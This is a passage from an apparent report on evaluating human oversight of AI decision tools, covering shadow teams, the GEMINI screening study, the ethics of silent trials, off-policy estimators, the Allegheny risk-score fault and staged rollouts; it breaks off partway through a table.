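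### Adding a second team of overseers

An agency can close part of this gap with a *shadow team*. At a benefits agency, officials would continue to decide each request without the AI. A second group would receive copies of the same files with the AI's output and record whether they accept or override it. The agency would not act on the second group's decisions.

The log also records what the AI would have done alone, so the agency can compare all three systems from the first section on the same live cases: the officials alone, the AI alone, and the officials with the AI. It should rotate people between the teams at random, or it may mistake a difference in skill for an effect of the software.

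The shadow team sees the normal mix of cases, with errors as rare as they are in practice. This avoids a weakness of laboratory tests, where overseers are more alert because errors are common. But rare errors also mean the test needs many cases. If the AI errs in 2% of requests, 1,000 requests contain only 20 errors. A catch rate of 60% measured on 20 errors has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. To narrow that to 5 points, the team would have to review about 18,400 requests, or 184 days' work for an official who handles 100 a day.

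Planting errors would shorten the test, and it is safer in shadow mode than in ordinary work because a shadow team's mistakes are logged but not acted on. The agency would still have to keep planted errors rare, or it would lose the advantage of a realistic error rate.

Members of the shadow team know that no claimant will appeal their decisions and no manager will ask them to defend an override. They might therefore read less carefully than they would at work, or disagree with the software more freely. As with the laboratory tests of radiologists, the agency can't simply adjust for these effects.

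Time pressure is easier to copy, at least in part. The agency can give the shadow team the same daily quota and send it files as they arrive, but it can't easily reproduce a full waiting room or a colleague who interrupts with an urgent question.

Contact with the affected person is the hardest part to reproduce. An official who doubts the AI's output might phone the claimant, but a second call from the shadow team would confuse the claimant and could affect the real case. The agency could instead pass on notes from the first official's call, but these would answer only the questions that official thought to ask without knowing what the AI had flagged.

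Selective labels are also still a problem. The agency can see from the log that the two teams disagreed, but it may need a full investigation to find out which was right.

A hospital that can't afford a second team can test its staff separately. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a silent run, ideally alongside tests of whether users understand the system and whether they are prone to automation bias or alert fatigue. *A questionnaire-based model to prioritize additional support during HIV testing encounters*, from October 2026, suggests a silent phase of 6 to 12 months, followed by a randomised trial. The silent phase would also check whether staff understand that the model's score is not a client's personal risk of HIV. Such checks can reveal a misunderstanding before it affects anyone, but they don't measure how often staff would make the right decision.

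### GEMINI: extra review when the AI disagrees

In a silent trial with a safety net, a person sees some of the AI's output, but only after the ordinary decision is recorded. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest part of the evidence here on this design. It reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women who attended screening in the Grampian region of Scotland between February and October 2023.

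Every mammogram went through the usual double reading, with arbitration where needed. These readers could not see the output of the AI, the same Mia product that Sharma and colleagues had tested by replay. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, two or three senior readers then reviewed the images with the AI's marks on them.

This happened in 1,345 cases. The senior readers recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. Four had already been through arbitration, and the arbiters had decided against recall.

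Because the routine decision came first, each woman served as her own comparison, and De Vries and colleagues could count the additional cancers without a separate control group. The extra review also provided outcomes that a purely silent trial would have lacked, because the recalled women had further tests soon afterwards instead of waiting for a tumour to become apparent.

The other 1,290 women had no such tests. The senior readers usually dismissed the flag because earlier mammograms showed no change or because the marked spot looked benign, and 63% of the extra reviews took them less than 30 seconds each. They may have been right to dismiss the flags, but Warren and colleagues found that arbiters dismissed many early cancers that the AI had flagged. The three-year follow-up that could reveal such mistakes in GEMINI isn't available yet.

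Knowing about the study may have changed the routine readings too. The readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers may have read more carefully because they knew about the study, though pandemic delays to screening could also explain the rise. A safety net could also make first readers less careful if they came to rely on it.

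The study also used the AI's hidden outputs to simulate other arrangements, much like the replays described earlier. It compared 17 workflows, all specified in advance, but only the extra review ran live. The main workflow combined that review with a simulated reduction in reading work, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever its output matched the first reader's decision not to recall a woman.

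| Workflow | Cancers detected | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of AI flags (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| AI replaces some second readings (simulated) | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The 31% saving holds only if one senior reader handles each extra review. GEMINI used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The simulation also assumes that first readers would behave the same way if they knew that, for most women, no other person would look at the images. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess such changes in behaviour.

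Some of the study's most useful findings concern technical problems. A coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. The AI also couldn't read about 10% of the examinations it did receive. Every woman still had two human readers, so neither problem affected her care. A service that had already given up its second readers would have had to find people to read those mammograms.

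During the study, the screening centre paused changes to its X-ray machines because earlier work suggested that such changes could affect the AI. A service that adopts the system will eventually have to update its machines, and GEMINI doesn't show what happens when it does.

### When a silent alarm concerns someone in danger

Hiding an AI's output protects patients from its mistakes, but it also withholds its correct warnings. If a silent system flags a patient as likely to die without treatment, the people running the trial have to decide whether to tell anyone.

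One argument for acting on predictions made during a silent trial is that clinicians already have a duty to respond to foreseeable risks. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, a set of ethical recommendations on AI in suicide prevention, suggests that a reliable and valid AI prediction may count as such a risk, which would give clinicians reason to respond with anything from a safety check to a formal assessment. The recommendations don't concern silent trials, but the reasoning extends to them because a hospital that had a reliable warning on its server could not easily call a patient's suicide unforeseeable.

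Researchers run a silent trial because they don't yet know whether the system is reliable, which makes it hard to justify acting on its alarms. In the first Toronto trial, acting on every alarm would have meant investigating every infant for an obstruction, and the follow-up tests can involve catheters and radiation. Kwong and colleagues defend silent trials because these trials keep unvalidated predictions away from patients. Even in GEMINI, where the system worked, fewer than 1 in 100 of the additional flags led to a cancer diagnosis, so such a flag justifies another look at the images but not a biopsy.

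The case for acting therefore depends on how often the alarms are right and how much harm a response could do. It gets stronger as more alarms prove correct. A hospital might reasonably ignore the first 20 alarms from an untested system, but if 15 of those patients then deteriorate, it would need a very good reason to ignore the next 20.

Some hospitals could avoid the problem by sealing the log until the trial ends, so that nobody knowingly ignores a warning. This is sensible while the system is unproven, but the choice not to look becomes harder to defend once there is good reason to think the alarms are accurate. If a doctor opens the log to fix a fault and sees an obvious tumour on a scan, the doctor is no longer relying on the AI's opinion and has the same duty as anyone else who notices a tumour.

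Acting on alarms can also distort the test. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff act on the 20 most worrying alarms, all of them correct, and prevent 10 of those 40 deteriorations. Only 30 of the 100 flagged patients then deteriorate, which makes the system look less accurate than it is. Excluding the 20 patients whom staff helped lowers the rate further, to 20 of 80, or 25%.

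GEMINI largely avoided this by recording the routine decision before anyone saw the AI's opinion. That works for breast screening, where a short delay does little harm, but less well for a cardiac arrest, where the alarm is useless within minutes. (A Copenhagen trial, described in a later section, deliberately withheld such alarms from its control group.) For emergencies, the trial's organisers need to decide beforehand who will watch the alarms, which ones call for a response, and what result would make them stop withholding alarms. They can then report cases where someone stepped in separately, and accept that the accuracy figures will be less certain.

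### Consent to a test that patients never notice

Patients can't tell that a silent trial is under way, so a hospital could easily run one without asking them. Ethics boards can waive consent for some research. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a review of international guidelines, identifies three conditions the guidelines share: the research would not be feasible without the waiver, it has important social value, and it poses minimal risk.

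A trial of the AI alone fits the last condition well if the hospital keeps the data secure. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) treats the silent period as a separate stage of research, between exploratory data work and trials that affect care. Each stage has its own ethical justification. An ethics board following this framework would reconsider consent at each stage, so a waiver for the silent period would not carry over to a trial in which doctors see the output.

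Hospitals don't always classify this work as research. Stanford treated its use of live records as quality improvement, and the Grampian health service classed GEMINI as a service evaluation that needed no ethics approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that shadow-mode studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but that the review board must also determine whether the AI is a medical device.

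A safety net weakens the case for waiving consent, because it lets the AI change what happens to a patient. In GEMINI, 44 women had further tests and turned out not to have cancer. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that when an AI trial may affect clinical decisions, researchers should at least tell patients about it, even if a board has waived consent.

In GEMINI, women received information about the study with their screening invitation, and 93 of the 17,421 who attended opted out. A screening service would therefore struggle to argue that informing women makes such a study impractical. An opt-out is still weaker than consent.

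Researchers can also ask patients whether they welcome the system. McCradden, London and colleagues list patient engagement among the things a silent trial can address. In Toronto, 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace their contact with the doctor. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to families before any later trial.

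## Estimating untaken decisions from records

Shadow mode records what an AI system would have output, but not what would have happened if someone had acted on it. An agency can sometimes estimate this from past decisions if it treated similar cases differently. For example, if officials double-checked some benefit requests and not others, the records contain evidence about both policies. Researchers call it *off-policy evaluation* when they use data produced under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed.

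*AI as an intervention* recommends the approach to developers of medical AI and says it is still largely unknown and under-used in that field. The paper also warns that the methods rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

### Weighting the records

Suppose a benefits agency's AI flags 1,000 requests and an official decides each one. The agency sends 200 of them, chosen at random, to a second reviewer who can correct mistakes. A later investigation finds harmful decisions, such as wrongful refusals, in 10 of the reviewed cases and 80 of the other 800. The agency wants to know how many harmful decisions the investigation would have found if the second reviewer had checked every case, or none.

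Each request had a 20% chance of review, so each reviewed request stands in for five. The *inverse-probability estimator* keeps the records that match the rule under evaluation and weights each by one over the chance of the decision taken:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × sum of (harm ÷ chance of the decision taken)

where n is the total number of cases, and harm is 1 if the case ended badly and 0 if it didn't.

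| Rule | Matching cases | Harms | Weight | Weighted harms | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 200 | 10 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50 | 5% |
| Review no case | 800 | 80 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 100 | 10% |

Review appears to halve the harm. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 to 8.7 percentage points, so the second reviewer almost certainly helped, but the agency can't be sure by how much.

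Here the weights give the same answer as two simple averages, 10 in 200 and 80 in 800. The weights matter when some cases are more likely to be reviewed than others. Suppose the agency reviews half of 500 large requests and a tenth of 500 small ones, and finds 25 harms among the 250 large requests reviewed and 1 among the 50 small ones. The raw rate of 26 in 300, or 8.7%, is too high because large requests go wrong more often and make up most of the sample but only half of all requests. The weighted total is 25 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 60 harms in 1,000 cases, or 6%.

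### When a decision was rare

The estimate becomes very unreliable if the agency seldom took the decision being evaluated. Suppose it had reviewed only 10 of the 1,000 flagged requests, and the true harm rate with review is still 5%. About 60% of the time, none of those 10 cases would end in harm and the estimate would be zero. About 32% of the time, one would, and because each reviewed case stands for 100 requests, the estimate would be 10%. Otherwise it would be at least 20%, so no possible estimate would equal the true rate of 5%.

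If h is the harm rate with review and p is the chance of review, the variance of the estimate is roughly

(h/p − h²)/n

| Chance of review | Standard error with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 points |
| 5% | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 7.1 points |

With a 1% chance of review, the agency would need about 20,000 flagged cases to match the precision it gets from 1,000 cases at 20%.

If the chance is zero, the weight is one divided by zero, so there is no estimate. The method therefore requires overlap, which means that in similar cases the old rule must sometimes have taken each decision the new rule might take. Oversight arrangements often lack overlap because software applies a fixed cut-off. DWP's model for benefit advances sends every request it scores as high risk to an official, so the records can't show what would have happened if the department had paid those requests without a check.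 There is some overlap for low-risk requests, because the department also sends officials a control group of requests regardless of score. This provides evidence about what officials would find if they checked more low-risk requests.

### Matching and doubly robust estimates

A simpler method discards the records that don't match. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used it to test rules for choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page. For one group of visitors, the site had picked the story at random from about 20. The researchers went through these visits one by one and asked which story a new rule would have picked. If it was the story the visitor had actually seen, they kept the visit, and otherwise they ignored it. The click rate among the visits they kept is the estimate for the new rule.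 (They call this method "replay", but it differs from the replay of earlier sections, which runs every old case through a new arrangement.)

A benefits agency could use this *matching estimator* if it had tossed a coin to decide whether each request got a second review. To evaluate a rule of reviewing only requests above £500, it would keep the larger requests that got a review and the smaller ones that didn't, and count the harms among them.

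The estimator needs past decisions made at random, ideally with every option equally likely, and cases that don't affect one another. It also discards half the data when there are two options and 95% when there are 20. Yahoo could still use it because it had about 40 million recorded visits from ten days in November 2009.

Li and colleagues also checked their estimates against the click rates of a rule that Yahoo was running live on other visitors over the same ten days. The two were very close on each day. Before making the comparison, the researchers counted repeated views of a story as one, because visitors in the live group often saw the same story several times, which may have made them less likely to click. Even on a simple news page, people's responses could depend on what they had seen before.

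Agencies can also fill the gaps with a statistical model that predicts the outcome of each case under each decision. This *direct method* uses all the data but is only as good as the model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine it with weighting:

estimate = average of [predicted harm + (actual harm − predicted harm) ÷ chance of the decision taken]

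The correction applies only to records that match the new rule. Suppose a model predicts that each of the 1,000 flagged requests has a 6% chance of harm if someone reviews it. It therefore predicts 60 harms overall, including 12 among the 200 reviewed requests. Only 10 harms occurred among those 200, so the correction is (10 − 12)/0.2 = −10, and the estimate is 50 harms in 1,000 requests, or 5%.

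The estimator is called *doubly robust* because it is accurate if either the model's predictions or the chances of review are accurate. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the product of the two errors. If the model's predictions are 2 percentage points too high and the agency's figure for the chance of review is off by 10%, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.2 points. The error would be 2 points using the model alone and 0.5 points (10% of the true 5%) using weighting alone.

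The method helps less when reviews are rare. If nothing in the file helps predict which requests will go wrong, the standard error with a 1% chance of review falls only from 7.1 points to 6.9. The method also cannot create overlap. If the agency never reviewed a type of case, the correction never applies to that type, and the estimate for it depends entirely on the model.

### More review changes the reviewer

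All three estimators assume that the second reviewer would do as well with 1,000 cases as with 200. If each review takes 15 minutes, 200 reviews take 50 hours. Without more staff, fitting 1,000 reviews into those 50 hours would leave three minutes per case. If these hurried reviews prevented a fifth of the harms instead of half, the harm rate would be 8%, not the 5% estimated from the records, and more data about 15-minute reviews would not reveal the error.

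Hiring four more reviewers would keep the time per case the same, but the new hires might be less skilled. The first official might also be less careful if they knew that a colleague would check every decision instead of one in five.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the same way for news stories, because a story stays the same when every visitor sees it, while a person given five times as many cases may work differently. Like the Dane County analysis, the methods assume no *interference*, meaning that one case doesn't affect another. D'Amour (2025) describes a related difference between software and people in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues. An agency can run an AI on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but it can't find out what an official who decided a case with the AI would have done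 without it.

An agency can look for signs of trouble in its records, for example by checking whether more errors got through in weeks when the reviewer had 400 cases than in weeks with 100. This comparison helps only if busy weeks don't also bring harder cases, and even then it is little help in predicting what would happen in a week with 1,000.

Overseers' trust in the software can also change, as Raji and Liu warned. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes estimating effects that allow for such spillover.

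Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, allow for changes in trust when an agency replaces one AI model with another. They start with a randomised trial of older models and make two main assumptions. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The second is that people trust a model more if it performs well on the type of case they are handling, so its correct predictions do more good and its wrong ones do more harm.

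In the paper's example, a patient has pneumonia. The trial included three models whose precision (the share of a model's positive findings that are right) was 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for patients of this type. The weakest model wrongly suggested bronchitis, and the other two correctly suggested pneumonia. A new model with a precision of 0.7 also suggests pneumonia. Under the assumptions, the patient would do no worse with the new model than with the weakest one, and no better than with the 0.8 model, which doctors would trust slightly more. Averaging these limits over all patients gives a range for the new model's effect.

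An earlier framework, *Just Trial Once* (2025), assumed that outcomes always improve with a model's overall performance. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold outside a narrow range of settings, because wrong predictions do more harm when people trust the model more. Their own assumptions could also fail, for example if doctors tend to do the opposite of what the model suggests. Trial data can sometimes disprove these assumptions but can never prove them. The method works best where someone can eventually establish the right answer for every case, so it suits diagnosis better than bail decisions. So far, the researchers have demonstrated it only in a partly simulated study.

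### When nobody chose at random

Officials usually choose cases for review because they find them worrying, rather than at random, and this can make a useful check look harmful. Suppose an official refers the 200 most worrying of 1,000 requests. Without review, 40 of those 200 would have ended in harm, but the reviewer prevents 20 of these harms. Another 40 harms occur among the 800 requests that the official didn't refer. The recorded harm rate is then 10% with review and 5% without it, so review appears to double the rate of harm, even though it halved the rate among the referred requests.

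Weighting can correct this if the file contains everything that both influenced the official's choice and affects the outcome. Statisticians call this condition *unconfoundedness*. When it holds, the agency can estimate the chance of review for each kind of request and proceed as before. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume it when they extend their framework from randomised trials to ordinary records.

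The condition is often implausible for oversight. Agencies have a person check the AI partly because the person may notice something the software can't, such as hesitation in a claimant's voice. If officials act on things nobody writes down, the agency needs a method that doesn't depend on knowing their reasons.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Courts and agencies often assign cases to whoever is available, so lenient and strict judges may see a similar mix of people. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this similarity in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to compare algorithms with judges, through a method they call *contraction*.

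Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to appear. To see how an algorithm would do at the stricter judge's release rate, researchers take the lenient judge's 90, rank them by the algorithm's risk score and remove the 20 with the highest scores. If 8 of those 20 had failed to appear, the algorithm would have had 6 failures among the remaining 70, compared with the stricter judge's 10.

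This works because the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people whom the stricter judge would have detained. It requires both judges to receive similar defendants, and it can't test a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. It also leaves out anyone whom the algorithm would have released but the lenient judge detained. D'Amour points out that combining records from several decision-makers can give tighter limits on an algorithm's performance than using only the most lenient one's.

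Kleinberg and colleagues published similar work on bail in 2018. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and credits the two teams with showing that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. That finding is compatible with the Dane County result, in which the PSA alone imposed more needless bail than the judge did, because the algorithms and judges were different. The two teams' finding also concerns algorithms deciding alone, so a court that gives the same algorithm to a judge as advice might see much less improvement, or none.

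An agency can use the same differences to study its overseers. Suppose it randomly assigns AI-flagged requests to officials. One official pays 90 of every 100, and 12 of those payments turn out to be fraudulent. Another pays 80, and 9 are fraudulent. The lenient official pays 78 honest claimants and the strict one pays 71. Since both have the same mix of requests, the strict official stops 3 more frauds and refuses 7 more honest people. As in the Dane County comparison, the agency can work this out by subtraction, without knowing which refused claimants were honest.

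As in Dane County, the comparison could fail if officials affected claimants in other ways, for example by warning them that the department prosecutes fraud.

### Cases near a cut-off

A fixed cut-off rules out weighting but can allow another comparison. Some AI systems decide the easy cases themselves and pass the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose a system passes on every case with an uncertainty score above 0.30. Cases that score 0.29 and 0.31 are nearly identical, but the AI decides the first and a person decides the second. If 70% of decisions are correct just below the cut-off and 78% just above it, handing over these cases raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) sets out the conditions for this estimate, mainly that neither the AI's accuracy nor the person's changes abruptly at the cut-off for some other reason.

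The result applies only to cases near the cut-off. It provides no evidence about the AI's confident mistakes, which score well below 0.30 and never reach a person, though an agency may worry more about those.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When no comparison can fill in the missing outcomes, an agency can calculate the best and worst cases. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment records for applicants its loan officers had approved but not for those they had refused. The following numbers are invented.

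| | AI would approve | AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 550 (44 defaulted) | 50 (20 defaulted) |
| Officers refused | 100 (outcome unknown) | 300 (outcome unknown) |

As in the comparison of the judge with the PSA, only the disagreements matter, here 150 of the 1,000 applications. Among the 50 that only the officers approved, the officers made 20 errors, and the AI would have made 30 by refusing people who repaid. Among the 100 that only the AI would have approved, the officers made 100 errors and the AI none if everyone would have repaid, and the AI 100 and the officers none if everyone would have defaulted. Overall, the AI would have made between 90 fewer errors than the officers and 110 more, a range of 20 percentage points in the difference between their error rates.

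The general formula is

width of the range = (1 + c) × share of cases that the AI would approve and the officers refused

where c is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of a default. Here c is 1 and the share is 10%. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because it comes from missing outcomes and not from chance.

A range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm doesn't settle whether to use the AI, but the agency can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The AI makes fewer errors than the officers if fewer than 45 of the 100 disputed applicants would have defaulted. Among the applicants whom both approved, the default rate was 8%. For the AI to make more errors, the officers would need to have spotted people more than five times as likely to default as others whom the AI also approved.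 That is possible if they interviewed the applicants but hard to believe if they saw only the same form as the AI.

The threshold also depends on how the agency weighs the two kinds of error. If a default is five times as bad as refusing a good borrower, the AI does better only if no more than 28 of the 100 would have defaulted. D'Amour notes that the two errors harm different people. A default mainly harms the lender, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant, so a lender that chose the weights alone might undervalue applicants' losses.

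### The child-welfare fault

An accident can produce evidence that no agency could ethically create on purpose. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score for each family. The county later discovered that a fault had made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how the staff had responded. Green cites this evaluation as an exception to the generally poor record of human oversight.

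When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which sends a social worker to investigate. The worker has the caller's account and can look up the family in the county's records, which contain hundreds of items. The tool uses those records to score each child from 1 to 20 on the chance of another referral and on the chance of removal from the home, and displays the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

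The main fault was that the live connection to the databases wrongly returned zeros for some items. A smaller problem was that some information, such as the alleged perpetrator's identity, changed after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The errors in effect created a test in live work, though no one knew it was a test.

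The study covered calls from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded cases with no score, cases that the law required the county to investigate, and cases with an investigation already open, since the worker had no decision to make about the score in these cases. That left 11,802 referrals.

| Cases | Screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct label "mandatory", before the tool | 58% |
| Correct label "mandatory", after the tool | 71% |
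| Displayed label "mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| Displayed label "mandatory", but wrong | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | around 30% |

The tool led workers to screen in more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones. The overall share screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it can.

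The workers also didn't follow the score blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11–15, they screened in those whose score was too low at nearly twice the rate of those whose score was right. They screened in families that should have had a mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, so they also overrode about a third of the correct ones. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing overestimates. A family could therefore face an unnecessary investigation because of a software fault, even with a person checking.

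The evidence is also limited because the corrected score is what the tool should have displayed, not the truth about the family. Overriding a correct label may therefore have been the right decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked the workers' decisions against later events. Among screened-in families with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgment, but nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families they screened out, which is the selective-labels problem again.

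The fault also wasn't random, because it affected families with particular items in their records. These families may have been unusually easy to recognise as high risk. There is some reason to suspect this. After the tool arrived, the county screened in 71% of the families who should have had a mandatory label, up from 58% before, which is odd if the displayed score made no difference for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't examine this directly, because they can't reproduce the fault on calls from before August 2016.

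They suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still see the original records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. Someone hired later might not develop the same skill. The tool also gave only a number, with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing the wrong inputs, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to check.

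These are informed guesses, since the researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions. But the study has an advantage over the laboratory tests described earlier in that it observed trained workers making real decisions about children. De-Arteaga and colleagues say a randomised trial of the same question would not be ethically feasible, because it would mean deliberately giving hotline staff false information about children at risk.

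### Places that adopt a tool at different times

When researchers compare decisions before and after a tool arrives, as they did in Allegheny County, they may mistake the effect of some other change for the tool's. The Allegheny researchers found no sign that policy or the type of calls changed at the time, but they had no second county for comparison. If several places adopt a tool at different times, researchers can use those still waiting as the comparison.

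Suppose one benefits office adopts a tool in March and its error rate falls from 10% to 8%. Over the same months, the rate at an office without the tool falls from 10% to 9%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of 1 percentage point. This assumes that both offices would have followed the same trend without the tool. If the second office adopts the tool in September, the agency gets another estimate to compare with the first.

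This estimate comes from an arrangement in full use, unlike the one from 200 reviewed cases. Officials in the first office have the tool for every case, so the result already includes any effects of workload, habit or growing trust. However, offices with enthusiastic managers may adopt first, and what works for them may not work elsewhere.

Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies of risk tools that use staggered adoption or fixed cut-offs, including one on bail in Kentucky. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize that study as finding that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants grew after the tool was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. An estimate based only on the counties that followed the tool most closely would therefore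 have been a poor guide to its effect in the rest of the state.

### Whose decisions are in the data

Estimating from records imposes no new decisions on anyone, but past decisions have already affected the people in the data. In the example of 1,000 flagged requests, 80 people suffered harm among the 800 whose cases got no second review. If review halves the harm, it would have protected about 40 of them. Leaving those 800 cases without a second review may be fair if the agency could do only 200 reviews and had no better way to choose, since random selection then gives everyone the same chance. It is much harder to justify if the agency had enough reviewers and withheld them to get better data.

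Accidents raise a similar issue. De-Arteaga and colleagues could do their study only because Allegheny County disclosed its fault. They praise the county for this, and point out that such faults are common but seldom disclosed. An agency that finds a fault like this should use the corrected scores to look for families it failed to investigate, as well as to learn how its staff performed.

The choice of assumption can also be an ethical decision. Steging and Zbiegień compare five ways of filling in the missing outcomes of defendants denied bail, and argue that each reflects a slightly different idea of justice. One records every detained defendant as someone who would have missed court. This assumes the earlier judges were always right, so past detention becomes proof of risk and helps justify future detention. Leaving these defendants out assumes that judges detained people for reasons unrelated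 to risk, which is unlikely. The defendants cannot disprove any of these assumptions, because the only evidence that could help them is how they would have behaved if released.

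## Staged rollouts

An agency can learn little from past records about what happens when its AI makes a kind of decision it has never been allowed to make. To find out, the agency has to let the new arrangement decide some real cases. In a staged rollout, it does this in steps. Each step ends at a *gate*, where the agency continues, stops or goes back according to conditions it set beforehand.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI to decide requests for advances and has already run it in shadow mode. Its plan might look like this:

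| Stage | Claimants | Human review | What the agency measures | It goes back a stage if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 at one office | An official checks every decision before it takes effect | Corrections by officials | Officials correct more than 15 decisions |
| 2 | 3,000 at the same office | An official checks every refusal | Wrongful refusals found by audit | The audit finds more than 30 |
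| 3 | 30,000 at all offices | An official checks a random tenth of refusals | Wrongful refusals at each office | Any office exceeds 1% of requests |

Each step in this plan exposes more people and also removes some of the human checking. An agency should usually make these changes separately, because if it makes both at once and harm increases, it won't know which change caused the increase.

The two changes also carry different risks. If the agency adds claimants but keeps every check, the arrangement stays the same, so results from the previous stage are still a fair guide, at least until officials become overloaded. Withdrawing a check creates a new arrangement. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of requests and officials catch 90% of those errors. Of 300 requests, 15 contain errors, and on average 1.5 of these reach a claimant. There is about a one in five chance that none will, and the stage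 will then appear error-free. Without the officials, all 15 would reach claimants. The agency therefore needs to know how many errors a check caught before withdrawing it.

### How little a clean stage proves

If each case has the same chance p of harm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

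(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Cases with no harm | Harm rates the stage can exclude |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

Britain makes 1.4 million benefit advances a year, so a harm rate just under 1% could mean nearly 14,000 harmed claimants. If one harm occurs among the n cases observed, the upper bound on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/n. The agency would then need about 470 cases to exclude rates above 1%, instead of the 300 needed if no harm occurs.

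The bound also assumes that the agency hears about every harm. If it hears about only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Reports can also arrive late. If a wrongly refused claimant needs eight weeks to win an appeal, and the agency handles 1,000 requests a week, about 8,000 more people will go through the system before the first appeal succeeds. The agency can avoid this by pausing between stages for as long as harm usually takes to appear.

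### Looking at the results more than once

In a rollout with gates, the agency checks the data repeatedly, and each check increases the chance of a false finding. If the new arrangement makes no difference, an agency that runs one ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If it tests after each of five equal batches of cases, the chance that at least one test shows an effect is about 14%, and with ten batches it is about 19%.

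Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. With five looks, one method counts a result only if chance would produce it less than 1.6% of the time. Another requires overwhelming evidence at the first look and loosens the threshold to nearly the usual 5% by the last. An agency can reasonably use a strict rule for declaring success and a looser one for pausing, since an unnecessary pause often does less harm than letting a harmful arrangement continue.

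A gate can also let a harmful system through if the count restarts after each harm. Suppose an agency requires 300 clean cases in a row. A system that harms 1% of people has only a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but with unlimited attempts it will eventually pass. On average this takes about 1,900 cases, including 19 harms. Restarting seems fair if engineers have changed the software after each harm, because the earlier cases tested an old version, but if the changes did nothing, the system still passed by luck. Limiting the number of attempts would make this less likely.

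### Letting offices adopt in random order

An agency with several offices can randomise the order in which they adopt the arrangement, which is called a *stepped-wedge* design. It resembles the previous section's comparison of early and late adopters, except that offices can't choose to go first.

The main danger is a trend over time. Suppose four offices adopt the new arrangement one after another, it has no effect, and error rates are falling everywhere because the agency has simplified its forms.

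| Period | Offices using the new arrangement | Offices using the old one | Error rate at every office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 11% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
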